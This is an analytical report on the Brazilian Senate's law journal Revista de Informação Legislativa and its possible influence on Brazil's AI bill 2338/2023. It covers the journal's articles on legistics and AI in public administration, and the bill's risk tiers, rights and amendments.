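# Revista de Informação Legislativa, the Brazilian Senate's law journal, on AI legislation

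## The journal and the AI bills before Congress

*Revista de Informação Legislativa* (RIL) is a quarterly law journal that Brazil's Federal Senate has published since March 1964. It is free to read online and carries signed articles, mostly on law, political science and international relations. Since 2019, the Brazilian Congress, which consists of the Senate and a larger lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has been considering bills to regulate artificial intelligence. During that time, RIL has published articles on AI, data protection and online platforms. The Senate also wrote the main AI bill, but the evidence that RIL's articles helped shape it is much weaker than the Senate's role in both might suggest.

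### What the journal is

The editors credit three founders: Senator Auro Moura Andrade, president of the Senate from 1961 to 1967; Isaac Brown, secretary-general of its presidency; and Leyla Castello Branco Rangel, whom they list as director from 1964 to 1988. The first issue is dated March 1964. A military coup began at the end of that month, and the journal appeared under a dictatorship for its first twenty-one years. A Senate office has produced every issue, originally the Legislative Information Service, which presumably explains the title, and now the Coordenação de Edições Técnicas, a unit of the Senate's publishing department.

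According to the mission statement in issue 250 of *Revista de Informação Legislativa* (April to June 2026), the journal exists to contribute to the analysis of the major subjects under discussion in Brazilian society and, consequently, in Congress. The statement contains no promise to advise senators on pending bills, but AI regulation is clearly one of the subjects it describes.

Deputies' advisers can read RIL's articles on AI for free. The journal's Creative Commons licence also lets anyone copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the author and share the result on the same terms.

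The journal's council has sixteen members, including Gilmar Mendes and Luiz Fux, justices of the Supreme Federal Court, whom the editors list only by their universities. Their membership adds to the journal's standing. The lists do not show what role, if any, council members have in individual articles.

The referees, who assess submissions, have more influence on what gets printed, and their listed affiliations understate the Senate's presence. Issue 250 names thirty referees, of whom three list the Senate as their employer and one lists the Instituto Legislativo Brasileiro, the Senate's own school. Two more, Fernando Meneguin and Cesar Rodrigues van der Laan, appear under academic affiliations, but their author notes in *Revista de Informação Legislativa* (2025), issues 247 and 248 respectively, describe them as legislative consultants of the Senate. At least six of the thirty referees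 therefore hold a Senate post. Issue 248 also lists one referee from the Chamber of Deputies, the other house of Congress, and another from the Chamber's training centre.

Senate staff write for the journal as well as assessing it. The eight contributors to issue 249 of *Revista de Informação Legislativa* (January to March 2026) include Ilana Trombka, the Senate's director-general, and Henrique Salles Pinto, a legislative consultant. Some people hold two roles in a single issue. Rubens Beçak, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, is both a referee and an author in issue 250. This is common enough in small journals and does not mean that anyone judged their own work, but the journal draws on a fairly small group of people, some of whom work for senators.

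An RIL article expresses only its author's views, though a reader who finds it on the Senate's website could easily take them for the Senate's. Referees advise the editors on whether to print it. By contrast, a committee's rapporteur, the member in charge of a bill, writes a committee report to recommend that colleagues pass, amend or reject the bill. The report often contains a complete new text of the bill, and the committee votes on it.

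The Senate's legislative consultants also publish discussion papers in a series called *Textos para Discussão*, which is separate from RIL. The consultants are career staff who do research and drafting for senators of every party, but they sign the papers themselves and the views are their own. These texts are easy to confuse because one consultant may help a rapporteur with a report, publish a discussion paper and send an article to RIL in the same year. Only the report has any formal standing in the passage of a bill.

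Issue 247 separates a contribution by invited authors from its nine ordinary articles. One of the invited authors, the federal judge Bruno Leonardo Câmara Carrá, sits on the journal's council. The issue's article on AI is one of the ordinary articles.

### The AI bills, 2019 to 2026

The earliest general AI bills in Congress were short and consisted mostly of principles. Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced Bill 5051/2019 in September 2019. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020 in the Chamber of Deputies in February 2020, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo introduced Bill 872/2021 in March 2021. Only Bismarck's bill passed either house. The Chamber approved it in September 2021 and sent it to the Senate.

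In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to write a single text to replace three AI bills. The commission held hearings that year and delivered its draft in December. In May 2023 Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, which largely follows the draft and sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. In August the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) to examine the bill. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur.

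On 28 November 2024, twelve days before the Senate passed the bill, Gomes issued a new version that eased the duties on high-risk uses. *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*, an analysis by the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, reports that he also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. Data Privacy Brasil opposed these changes and is not neutral, but the changes it describes are specific and easy to check against the two versions. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December and shelved Bill 21/2020.

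Since then the bill has been in the Chamber. Deputies created a special committee for it in April 2025, according to *Urgency of transparency and greater participation of civil society*, Transparência Brasil's open letter on the debates. The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba.

In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the special committee to vote by 9 June and the full house by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June, about a day after that article appeared, Motta postponed the vote and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro had not finished his report either, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA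 nesta semana*.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, except that the Superior Electoral Court had imposed its own strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

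The AI bill was still stalled after the election. On 23 November the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) wrote in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* that a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies had managed to delay it, along with a separate bill on competition in digital markets, and that the government had begun to treat the group as a caucus. Four days later, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) still named Ribeiro as the AI bill's rapporteur. The article quotes a campaigner who accuses him of hollowing out the regulation, and notes that he had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a trip paid for with public money. These charges come from his critics, but they suggest that the text he eventually presents may be looser than the Senate's.

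By 3 December the Chamber had passed the digital markets bill, one of the two delayed bills, and Motta was celebrating the result in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Brazilian newspapers sometimes discuss the two bills together, but the one that passed does not regulate AI. Its passage does show that the caucus Leitão describes can lose.

The AI bill has little time left this year. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, reports a three-week push to clear pending votes before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority. Newly elected deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. Many unfinished bills lapse when a legislature ends, but the Chamber's rules exempt those that came from the Senate, so Bill 2338/2023 should survive. Its special committee will end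 with the current legislature, as all temporary committees do. The bill will probably return to the Senate, because the constitution gives senators the final decision on any changes the Chamber makes.

### How long an article takes

RIL prints the date on which it received each article, and these dates can be set beside the calendar of the bills.

One article on AI reached the editors in May 2022, when the commission of jurists was still at work and Brazil's only AI bills were the three short ones. The journal published it in the issue for January to March 2023. By then the commission had delivered its draft and disbanded, but Pacheco had not yet introduced Bill 2338/2023.

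By contrast, the AI article in issue 247 came out too late for the Senate vote. In it, Davi Augusto Santana de Lelis, who teaches administrative law at the Federal University of Viçosa, asks what an AI system is in law when a public authority uses it, and he bases his answer on continental European law. The journal received the article in October 2024, about two months before the Senate voted, and published it in the July–September 2025 issue. During those nine to eleven months, Gomes rewrote the bill, the Senate passed it, and the Chamber set up its own committee.

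Two articles are a small sample, and the date of receipt doesn't show exactly what an author knew, since authors often revise during peer review. But refereed quarterlies ordinarily take most of a year to publish an article, and this delay makes it harder for RIL to fulfil its mission. No article on this timetable could have commented on the version of 28 November 2024 before the vote of 10 December. A senator who wanted to know what deleting the worker protections would do had twelve days to find out, and had to ask a consultant, a lobbyist or a campaign group.

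A journal like this can address questions that stay open for longer than a year, such as whether Brazil needs a general AI law at all and how administrative law should handle automated decisions. Slow refereeing does little harm to work on such questions and may even help.

Because the Chamber has been slow, Lelis's article could still be in time for a second Senate vote. It appeared in issue 247, seven months or more after the Senate first voted on the bill. More than a year after the issue came out, the bill is still unfinished, and if the deputies amend it, the senators will have to decide on the changes. That timing would be luck, which the journal cannot plan for.

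### How much the journal prints on the subject

The journal seems to publish little about AI, judging by the one recent issue that can be counted by title. Issue 247 contains ten articles. Lelis's is the only one about AI, and it fills 28 of the issue's 237 pages. Another, by Thales Torres Quintão and Isabele Batista Mitozo, deals partly with data protection. It examines the ombudsman offices of town councils in Minas Gerais and their policies on transparency and personal data. No title concerns online platforms. The remaining articles range from public concessions and the taxation of corrupt companies to the legal philosophy of Frederick Schauer.

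The front matter of the next three issues, 248 (October to December 2025), 249 and 250, gives the authors' names and posts but not the titles of their articles, so the articles cannot be counted by subject. Guessing an article's subject from its author's career would be worse than having no figure. The journal has also become thinner, from 196 pages in issue 248 to 122 in issue 249 and 130 in issue 250.

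One AI article in ten is a respectable share for a general law journal, but that was only one article in three months, when the Chamber's new committee was supposed to be working through a long and contested bill. Nobody could follow the bill by reading RIL, and it would be odd to expect the journal to have shaped it.

### Did Congress use it?

The deletion of the worker protections is an example of good evidence of influence. A named organisation made a request, the rapporteur had the power to act on it, and the change in the text matched the request. Data Privacy Brasil was able to show all of this in a short analysis.

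No comparable evidence is available for RIL, such as a citation of one of its AI articles in the CTIA's reports or hearings, so the claim of influence rests on the journal's proximity to senators. Issue 247, for instance, which contains Lelis's article on AI, opens with a list of the Senate's governing board. The list includes two of the senators most involved in AI legislation, Eduardo Gomes, who is the CTIA's rapporteur, and Styvenson Valentim, who introduced Bill 5051/2019. They are listed because they hold office on the board, and their names there are not evidence that either of them read the article (p. 37).

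Lelis's article was not yet in print when the Senate passed its text in December 2024, so the published version cannot have influenced it. The commission of jurists could not have used the published version of the article received in May 2022, because it finished its work that December. That article was, however, available throughout the CTIA's roughly sixteen months, from August 2023 to December 2024. If either article influenced the Senate's bill in published form, it was this one.

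Even if a complete search of the committee's papers found no mention of RIL, the journal could still have influenced the bills. Rapporteurs write their reports to win votes and don't have to cite everything the drafters read. Legislative consultants referee for the journal and write for it, so a consultant could have used an article's argument in advice that shaped a clause, without anyone citing the article. An author might also have spoken to a senator's staff, or made the same case at a seminar months before the article appeared. No influence by any of these routes has been documented.

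If a clause in Bill 2338/2023 closely resembled a proposal in an RIL article, that would be weak evidence of influence, because Brazilian legal scholars and the bill's drafters were reading many of the same foreign models, above all the European Union's. Showing influence would require something distinctive, such as an unusual definition or phrase, that appeared in the article and then in a later draft of the bill, but not in the sources they shared.

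Citations by other scholars would be easier to find, but they would show whether the articles have readers at universities, which is a different question. Google Scholar, Latindex and the Brazilian government's Capes portal all index the journal, which makes its articles easy to find but doesn't show that anyone has relied on them.

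## Whether Brazil needs an AI law and how to draft one

Two RIL articles start from opposite assumptions about new legislation. Melo Júnior and Oliveira (2023), in *Contributos da Legística para a elaboração do marco legal da inteligência artificial*, assume that Brazil needs an AI law and ask how Congress should write it. Lelis (2025), in *Nem rápido, nem devagar*, concludes that public authorities can use AI under existing administrative law.

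### Legistics and ordinary legal scholarship

Legistics is the study of how to make laws well, from the decision to legislate to the evaluation of the law once it is in force. Melo Júnior and Oliveira, a judge and a law professor from the state of Tocantins, use a table by the Swiss jurist Charles-Albert Morand to contrast it with dogmatics, the ordinary legal scholarship in which scholars take the law as given and work out what it requires. Scholars of dogmatics deduce answers from a hierarchy of rules and ask whether a decision conforms to them, as a court would. In legistics, scholars reason from ends to means and consider a rule good if it achieves its purpose, which a political or administrative body checks.

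Suppose a law gave people the right to have a human official review any refusal issued by a computer. A scholar of legal dogmatics would ask what counts as a refusal, while someone trained in legistics would ask how often the reviews change the outcome and whether a cheaper rule would protect people equally well.

The two also argue that legistics is a science by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who expected a research programme to have a fixed core of assumptions and to keep growing. Their evidence is thin, mostly that the field has agreed principles and research groups in Minas Gerais and Geneva. For the AI bills, their more important claim is that lawyers should not draft alone, because legistics draws on economics, sociology and linguistics as well as law.

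### Need, urgency and the "crisis of the law"

Writing while Bill 21/2020 was before the Senate, they argue that developers and investors need to know which rules will apply to them, and that consumers need protection from harm and someone to hold liable. They also worry that, without an AI law, officials might extend old statutes by analogy and block useful systems. They consider a law urgent because Brazilian courts and hospitals were already using AI, so disputes would soon reach regulators and judges, and because investors would prefer a country with clear rules.

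Most of these reasons would apply to any new technology. Melo Júnior and Oliveira do not look for gaps in the statutes Brazil already had, such as the consumer code and the 2018 general data protection law (LGPD). This omission is awkward because the first principle they recommend to legislators is to check that a law is necessary.

They use "crisis of the law" to mean two problems, both taken from the legistics scholar Marta Tavares de Almeida. The first is that citizens do not recognise themselves in the laws parliament passes, and so question the state's legitimacy. The second is that the welfare state has produced so much legislation that lawmakers struggle to communicate with the people who must obey it. Congress passed 870 ordinary laws between 2017 and 2021, although the count alone is weak evidence about their quality.

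In *Dinâmicas sociotécnicas da regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Silva and Garcia searched the records of both houses of Congress and found 106 federal proposals on AI. Congress had enacted only one, a criminal measure. Eight of the 29 proposals to regulate AI had stalled or failed, compared with one of the 37 that would create or change crimes. They conclude that Brazil has plenty of bills but lacks the means to turn them into working supervision. Better drafting might help with that, but it can't secure the votes to pass a bill.

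### The seven principles and the AI bills

Melo Júnior and Oliveira complain that nobody had used legistics to prepare the bills. Bills 21/2020 and 872/2021 import principles from abroad, mainly from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and from the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI. The two authors have no quarrel with foreign models, but they want a method for turning them into good law. For this they turn to the Mandelkern report, a European report of 2001 on better regulation, which sets out seven principles:

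- **Necessity:** make a rule only if there is a real need for it.
- **Proportionality:** balance the advantages of the rule against the burdens it puts on citizens.
- **Subsidiarity:** legislate at the level closest to the citizen.
- **Transparency:** give people access to the preparatory work.
- **Responsibility:** establish what effects the rule will have and monitor how it works in practice.
- **Accessibility:** make sure citizens can find and consult the rule.
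- **Simplicity:** publish legislation that people can understand.

The tools for putting these into practice are public consultation, impact assessment, periodic review, the consolidation of scattered laws, and programmes to simplify legislation and give people access to it.

The second half of the article, where they apply all this to AI, is uneven. They write that proportionality means protecting human rights without holding up the technology. Few people would disagree, but the principle does not settle where the balance lies. Their use of subsidiarity is confused. They define it as legislating close to the citizen but apply it as a duty to give programmers and investors legal certainty. In a federation like Brazil, their definition raises the question of whether states and cities should write some of the rules on AI, which they do not discuss.

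Their discussion of objectives is more useful. They argue that lawmakers should first define the problem and the goal, then compare possible instruments, choose one, and later evaluate the result and adapt the law. They find that the explanatory statements attached to the Senate's AI bills did not define the goals clearly, which would make it hard to judge later whether the law had worked.

They distinguish three ways of judging a law, following the legistics scholar Luzius Mader. A law is effective if people behave as it prescribes, efficacious if it achieves its objective, and efficient if its benefits justify its costs, including non-financial ones. A law can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, if a law made companies publish a report on each AI system, every company might comply without anyone being safer.

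Their best point about drafting is that specialists in each affected field should study a bill's likely effects before Congress passes it. The Senate's commission consisted only of jurists, and they would have added sociologists, scientists, economists, business people and programmers. They knew that the commission would hold public hearings, but reply that outsiders can speak at a hearing while only the jurists deliberate. The objection is fair, but they do not consider that a mixed commission would also give companies a say in drafting the rules that bind them.

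They conclude that legistics can guide how Congress writes an AI law, while the choice of policy belongs to the legislators. The two are hard to separate. Necessity bears on whether to legislate at all, and a commission that included programmers and business people would probably choose different policies as well as different wording. It would be easier to tell what legistics adds if they had redrafted even one clause of a bill.

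Generative AI has since created a drafting problem that earlier writers did not foresee. Silva (2026) argues in *Fluência sem compreensão*, a Senate discussion paper rather than an RIL article, that AI has made it easy to produce text that looks like a bill without improving the capacity to check it, so a bill can contain policy choices that nobody consciously made. He proposes that legislators disclose their use of AI and that qualified staff review the text.

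### AI as the motive of a decision

Lelis in effect asks whether Brazil needs an AI law, a question Melo Júnior and Oliveira pass over quickly. He tests whether the old law still works in one area, public administration.

He begins with what lawyers call the "legal nature" of a thing, meaning the legal category that determines which rules apply to it. He treats assigning a category as a decision made for a purpose, not as the discovery of an essence. He wants citizens to be able to challenge AI-assisted decisions without waiting for new legislation.

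His next premise is that AI is a technology, not a technique. A technique is a way of making or doing something with an instrument, while a technology also includes the knowledge behind the instrument and changes the society that adopts it. When a learning system assesses applicants, mathematical correlations replace part of an official's reasoning, so he thinks the law cannot treat the system as a tool that only speeds up the official's work.

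His definition of AI excludes much government software, such as spreadsheets that add up budgets, parking meters, apps that hold bus fares, and chatbots with a fixed menu of options. If one of these goes wrong, the citizen challenges the resulting decision in the usual way. The definition includes facial recognition and predictions of reoffending. He later blurs the boundary by also counting "expert systems", which do not learn and may only translate a regulation into code. It is hard to see how these differ from the tax-return program he gives as an example of an ordinary algorithm.

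He then asks where AI fits in the theory of the administrative act, a formal decision by a public authority that has legal effects, such as granting or refusing a benefit. He lists ten requirements of a valid act and eliminates all but the motive, meaning the facts and legal grounds on which the act rests. AI cannot be the author, for example, because only a person or body with legal powers can issue an act, and it cannot be the purpose because technology is not an end in itself.

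This answer is attractive because it draws on a doctrine that Brazilian law already has, the theory of determining motives. Under this theory, an authority's decision is invalid if the facts it relied on turn out to be false. Lelis finds that Brazil's administrative procedure law requires a motive, as do similar laws in Spain and across Spanish-speaking Latin America.

By Lelis's own definition, however, a motive is the actual situation that supports the act, while a prediction is only a claim about that situation. If a system wrongly reports that an applicant earns too much, the output exists but the high income does not. It would be more accurate to treat the output as evidence of the motive. Lelis comes close to this when he compares AI to the statistics and expert opinions that officials have long consulted. His practical conclusions would mostly still hold, but AI would no longer have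 a legal nature of its own.

### The rival positions

Huergo Lora, in *El uso de algoritmos y su impacto en los datos personales*, thinks "algorithm" is too imprecise a term to have a legal nature. When a program merely applies a rule, only the rule has legal force, and a result that departs from it is unlawful whether a programmer or a clerk made the mistake. A prediction, by contrast, may trigger an automatic decision or serve as a kind of report for a human to weigh.

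Lelis replies that if the many systems an authority might use had no legal nature, citizens would have no uniform guarantees across them. But his position is closer to Huergo Lora's than he suggests. When nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, he would let officials treat the answer as a non-binding technical opinion, which is much like Huergo Lora's report.

In *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, Boix Palop (2026) repeats his earlier argument that algorithms work as regulations, the general rules that an administration issues. He argues that when code fixes in advance how officials will decide a whole class of cases, it does the same job as a regulation and should be subject to the same duties of publication and procedure. He concedes that most Spanish scholars have rejected this view.

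Lelis, who developed his article in a research group that Boix Palop co-leads, accepts the comparison for expert systems, whose code reproduces a regulation that an authority has already made. A learning system would in effect make the rules itself. He argues that countries would have to change their constitutions and statutes to recognise its output as a regulation, because only a competent authority can issue regulations and it must follow a set procedure. But Boix Palop asks only for the substance of those guarantees, adapted to software. For example, an agency could publish its code as it publishes a regulation, even if the code is not formally a regulation.

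Antonio David Berning Prieto proposes a new legal category just for algorithms. Lelis objects that this would leave citizens unprotected until the category existed, and that every later technology would need another. Tahirí Moreno's *La actuación administrativa algorítmica* (2025) offers another proposal, also based on the general theory of acts.

### A benefit refused on a prediction

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit for households below an income limit. A machine learning system predicts that she is hiding income, and the agency denies her application.

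Lelis argues that an official with the power to decide must sign the refusal and answer for it. The agency must explain in writing, as a human would, the rule, the facts and how they connect, so a bare "no" or a risk score is not enough. He also wants the agency to set a minimum level of reliability for the system's answers. The system should be able to show which past cases most influenced its answer, so that the official can check whether they resemble the current one.

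A court can then annul the refusal if the motive is false, irrelevant or unlawful, or if the act fails to meet another requirement, such as being issued by a competent official. The applicant does not need to see the code. If her records show that her income is below the limit, she should win, however accurate the system is on average.

Some neural networks are too complex for anyone to explain intelligibly how they reached a prediction. The refusal would be invalid without reasons, so Lelis suggests treating the prediction as a non-binding opinion that supplies the reasons for the decision. He does not explain how an opinion without reasons could do this. His proposal is consistent only if the official must find independent grounds, for instance by asking for the woman's bank records and refusing her only if they show too much income. He also mentions a stricter option, banning systems that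 nobody can audit.

Existing law works fairly well here because a court can check the woman's income. It works less well if the agency lends money and refuses her because the system predicts that she will not repay. She could challenge the data or the reasons, but she could hardly show that the prediction was wrong, because no document can disprove a prediction about the future. Huergo Lora points out that mistaken refusals are hard to discover, since nobody learns whether the person would have repaid.

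Individual appeals are also a poor way to find an error that affects many people. Spain requires electricity companies to use a program called BOSCO to decide who gets a discount for vulnerable customers. It returns yes or no without reasons. In 2018 the campaign group Civio found that BOSCO was refusing some widows and large families who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. According to Boix Palop, the authorities called BOSCO a mere support tool and pointed out that people could appeal, which is the remedy Lelis relies on. Civio lost before the transparency council and two lower courts, and the Supreme Court ordered disclosure only on 11 September 2025.

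BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not learn, so it is an easier case than the one Lelis worries about most. He could fairly reply that Civio won under an existing transparency law, but winning took seven years.

Some of Lelis's safeguards, such as reliability thresholds and access to training data, also go beyond what the general duty to give reasons clearly requires. He would have agencies write these into tenders and internal guidelines, but a reluctant agency could leave them out, whereas a statute could make them compulsory. His claim that current law needs no change is therefore too strong.

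He is also wrong to propose "differential privacy" as a way to disclose parts of a company's code without revealing trade secrets. The technique adds random noise to protect information about individuals, and it does not hide code.

### Private companies

None of this applies to a private bank that refuses a loan. Only a public authority, or someone acting for it, can issue an administrative act, so the bank needs no motive in Lelis's sense. His argument affects companies mainly when they supply public agencies, through the conditions that agencies put in their contracts. The companies' other customers have to rely on consumer law and on the LGPD's rule on automated decisions.

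Private companies sometimes have stricter duties than public bodies. Boix Palop notes that Spain makes companies explain to their workers the algorithms used to hire them or assign orders, while public bodies have faced weaker requirements for similar systems.

Lelis does not discuss Bill 2338/2023. Even if he is right about public administration, his argument is more useful as a guide to what a general AI law should add for public authorities than as a reason to reject such a law, which would also bind companies. Public authorities already have to give reasons for their decisions, so Congress could concentrate on what an individual appeal cannot provide, such as testing before use and checks for errors across many cases.

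## Risk-based rules in Bill 2338/2023 and the data protection law

The RIL article closest in subject to Bill 2338/2023 is Barbosa and Pinheiro's *Inteligência artificial no Brasil: avanços regulatórios*, a 31-page article on Brazil's progress in regulating AI. It appeared in the issue for October to December 2023, so the Senate's AI committee could have consulted it for about a year before finishing its work. Dalmoro (2025), who works for the Senate, cites it in the introduction to *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, a study of how senators changed the bill. He uses it as background on the history of AI, covering the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in writing, and the "AI winters", when investment in research fell.

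The argument over the bill's risk rules is easier to follow in the Senate's committee papers, which are separate from RIL. The two most important versions of the bill are the one Senator Pacheco introduced in May 2023 and the one Senator Gomes, the rapporteur, presented on 3 December 2024, a week before the Senate's vote. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, shows that senators then accepted an amendment on online content and reworded article 44.

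In both versions, the level of risk depends mostly on how a technology is used. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which carries little risk when used to unlock a phone and much more when used to monitor crowds.

### How the bill sorts AI systems

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) required the supplier to make a preliminary assessment of every system's risk before selling it or putting it into service. The supplier had to keep a record even if it found the risk to be low. The supervising authority could reclassify the system, and a false or incomplete assessment could lead to penalties.

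The assessment is optional in the version of 3 December 2024, which Gomes presented to the committee in the *Complementação de Voto*. A company that does one may receive favourable treatment if the authorities later punish it, and may get priority when they check that its system complies with the law. A sector regulator can still order a company to do the assessment.

The next step is to check whether the bill bans the use outright as an "excessive risk". Both versions ban systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also ban public authorities from giving citizens a general score that unfairly decides their access to services. The later version also bans autonomous weapons, systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, systems that use people's personality or past to predict whether they will commit a crime, and real-time remote biometric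 identification in public places.

The longer list of prohibitions is less strict than it looks. The bill exempts systems used only for national defence, so its ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the armed forces. The ban on predicting crime overlaps with an item on the high-risk list that allows administrative authorities to profile people to predict offences. A court would have to decide which uses are banned and which are allowed as high-risk.

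The ban on biometric identification has four exceptions, including the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants. Pacheco's text let the police use such systems only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, though it did not call this rule a ban. The later text requires no further law, and for a crime in progress the police only have to inform a judge immediately.

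A legal use can still be high-risk. Pacheco listed fourteen high-risk uses and Gomes twelve. Both lists include critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, courts, health care and border control. Gomes left out credit scoring and narrowed several other items. In his version, for example, software that evaluates students is high-risk mainly when it is a determining factor in their admission or academic progress. He also exempted any system that does not influence the outcome or that performs only a narrow procedural task.

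Regulators can later add a use to the high-risk list if it meets at least one of eleven criteria, such as harm to a vulnerable group, harm that is hard to reverse, or a system too opaque to supervise. They must first consult the public and analyse the effects of the new rule. Under Pacheco's text, they could also have extended the list of banned uses.

Pacheco also included a criterion for large-scale use, which Gomes deleted, arguing that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data. That reason doesn't address the criterion, which concerned how many people a system affects, over what area and for how long. A program trained on very little data can still operate on a large scale, for example by deciding the applications of a million people.

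### Duties, rights and supervision

The main duties fall on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Developers must log how the system operates, test its safety and give users enough information to interpret the results. Deployers, the companies or public bodies that use the system, must test it for accuracy and discrimination, reduce any bias and document how far humans oversee it. The developer or deployer who puts the system on the market must first assess its likely effects on fundamental rights. Sector regulators may relax or waive some of these duties.

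The bill gives public bodies extra duties. They must record who used a high-risk system, in what case and why, and must stop using it if they cannot substantially reduce the risks that the impact assessment finds. These rules would supply some of the system-wide checks missing from Lelis's argument in RIL. Public bodies must also publish their preliminary assessments, though the bill does not clearly require them to carry out any.

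The two versions differ most on the rights of the people affected. Pacheco gave everyone a right to an explanation, whatever the system's level of risk, and a right to contest decisions that significantly affected them. In Gomes's version, everyone has the right to privacy, to freedom from unlawful discrimination and to know that they are dealing with AI. Only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, contest the result or ask for a human to review it.

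The National System for the Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA), a network of regulators, would oversee these rules. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deve votar regulamentação da IA nesta terça*. Sector regulators would lead in their own markets, and the coordinating authority would regulate directly only where no sector regulator exists. It would also issue general rules, but the bill gives it no hierarchical power over the other regulators.

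This arrangement could cause disputes. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) includes questions put to the lawyers about whether "residual regulator" is a legal concept at all, and how the role fits with a power to set guidelines that sector regulators must follow. A banking regulator that disagreed with the ANPD would have good reason to raise the same questions.

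### Software that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to score 2,000 job applicants, and its recruiter interviews only the top 50. One rejected applicant suspects that the program lowered her score because of a two-year gap in her work history.

Recruitment was on Pacheco's high-risk list, and the supplier would have had to record that classification before selling the program. The applicant would have learned in advance that a program would score her, what kinds of data it used and what role humans played. After the rejection, she could have asked for the main factors behind her score. The company would have had fifteen days to answer, with one extension of the same length for a complex case. She could then have corrected wrong data, challenged the method as statistically unreliable and asked for a human review. The company could have refused the review only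 if it was demonstrably impossible.

Recruitment is still high-risk in Gomes's version, so the developer and the supermarket would have to test the program and document the results. The applicant would have a right to an explanation within a "reasonable" time, to be defined by the coordinating authority. The text no longer lists in detail what the explanation must contain. She could contest her score and would have a right to ask for human review, but that right would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Hiring in supermarkets has no obvious sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably supervise it.

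The supplier might argue that its program is exempt because it only sorts applications and the recruiter decides. That argument should fail, since a score that determines who gets an interview clearly influences the result. Under Pacheco's text, the supplier would have had to write down its reasoning beforehand, and the authority could have checked it. Gomes's text would let the supplier treat the program as exempt, and perhaps nobody would notice until an applicant complained or a regulator asked.

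If the supermarket later used the same program to choose which employees to dismiss, the law would treat it as the program's developer, with a developer's duties. Three amendments would have removed this rule for cases where only the purpose changed. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose alone can change the level of risk. That is surely right here, since an employee with a bad score could lose her income, whereas an applicant loses an interview.

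### What article 20 of the LGPD already gives her

Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, already gives the applicant some protection. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that profile them for work or credit. On request, the company must explain the criteria and procedures it used, unless they are trade secrets. If it withholds them as trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

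The original 2018 wording provided for review by a human. A 2019 amendment removed the reference to a human, so a company can argue that running the application through software again is enough.

Article 20 covers the supermarket's applicant only if the decision was "solely" automated. It applies if the program rejected everyone below fiftieth place automatically, but if the recruiter glanced at the ranking and approved it, the company can reply that a human made the decision. The bill would largely close this gap, because its rights cover a high-risk system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions. It would also restore human review, with the qualifications already described, and make the company look for bias before anyone complained. Rejected applicants can rarely check for bias themselves, since they don't see how the program scored the others.

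Article 20 of the LGPD applies at every level of risk, so in that respect it reaches further than the bill. Because Gomes's high-risk list no longer names credit scoring, someone refused a loan by an automated system might have to rely on article 20 alone, unless regulators treated credit as an essential service or added it to the list. That person would keep their existing LGPD rights under the bill but might gain little more.

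Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023), in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, find several points where the bill and the LGPD meet, and describe the ANPD as a key authority for regulating AI. The analysis is the agency's own and appeared in a consumer law journal, not in RIL. Agencies tend to favour wider powers for themselves, but the overlap is real. If a different body supervised AI in recruitment, the supermarket might have to answer to both that body and the ANPD over the same rejected applicant.

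### The amendments on risk

In July 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the preliminary assessment. Gomes rejected the amendment in his *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November because the assessment was important for classifying systems by risk, but in the same document he made the assessment voluntary. He said this partially accepted an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, although by his own summary her only proposal on the assessment was a faster way to accept analyses by foreign authorities.

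Five days later he rejected four more amendments on assessments, saying he had already eased the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom. The two answers are hard to reconcile. If the assessment matters for classification, making it optional weakens the classification, and the companies with the riskiest products have the least reason to do one voluntarily.

Mecias de Jesus also wanted to remove real-time biometric identification from the list of banned uses. Gomes refused because such systems make errors, especially with groups that already face discrimination. His written answer breaks off mid-sentence, a small example of the drafting problems that worried Melo Júnior and Oliveira in RIL.

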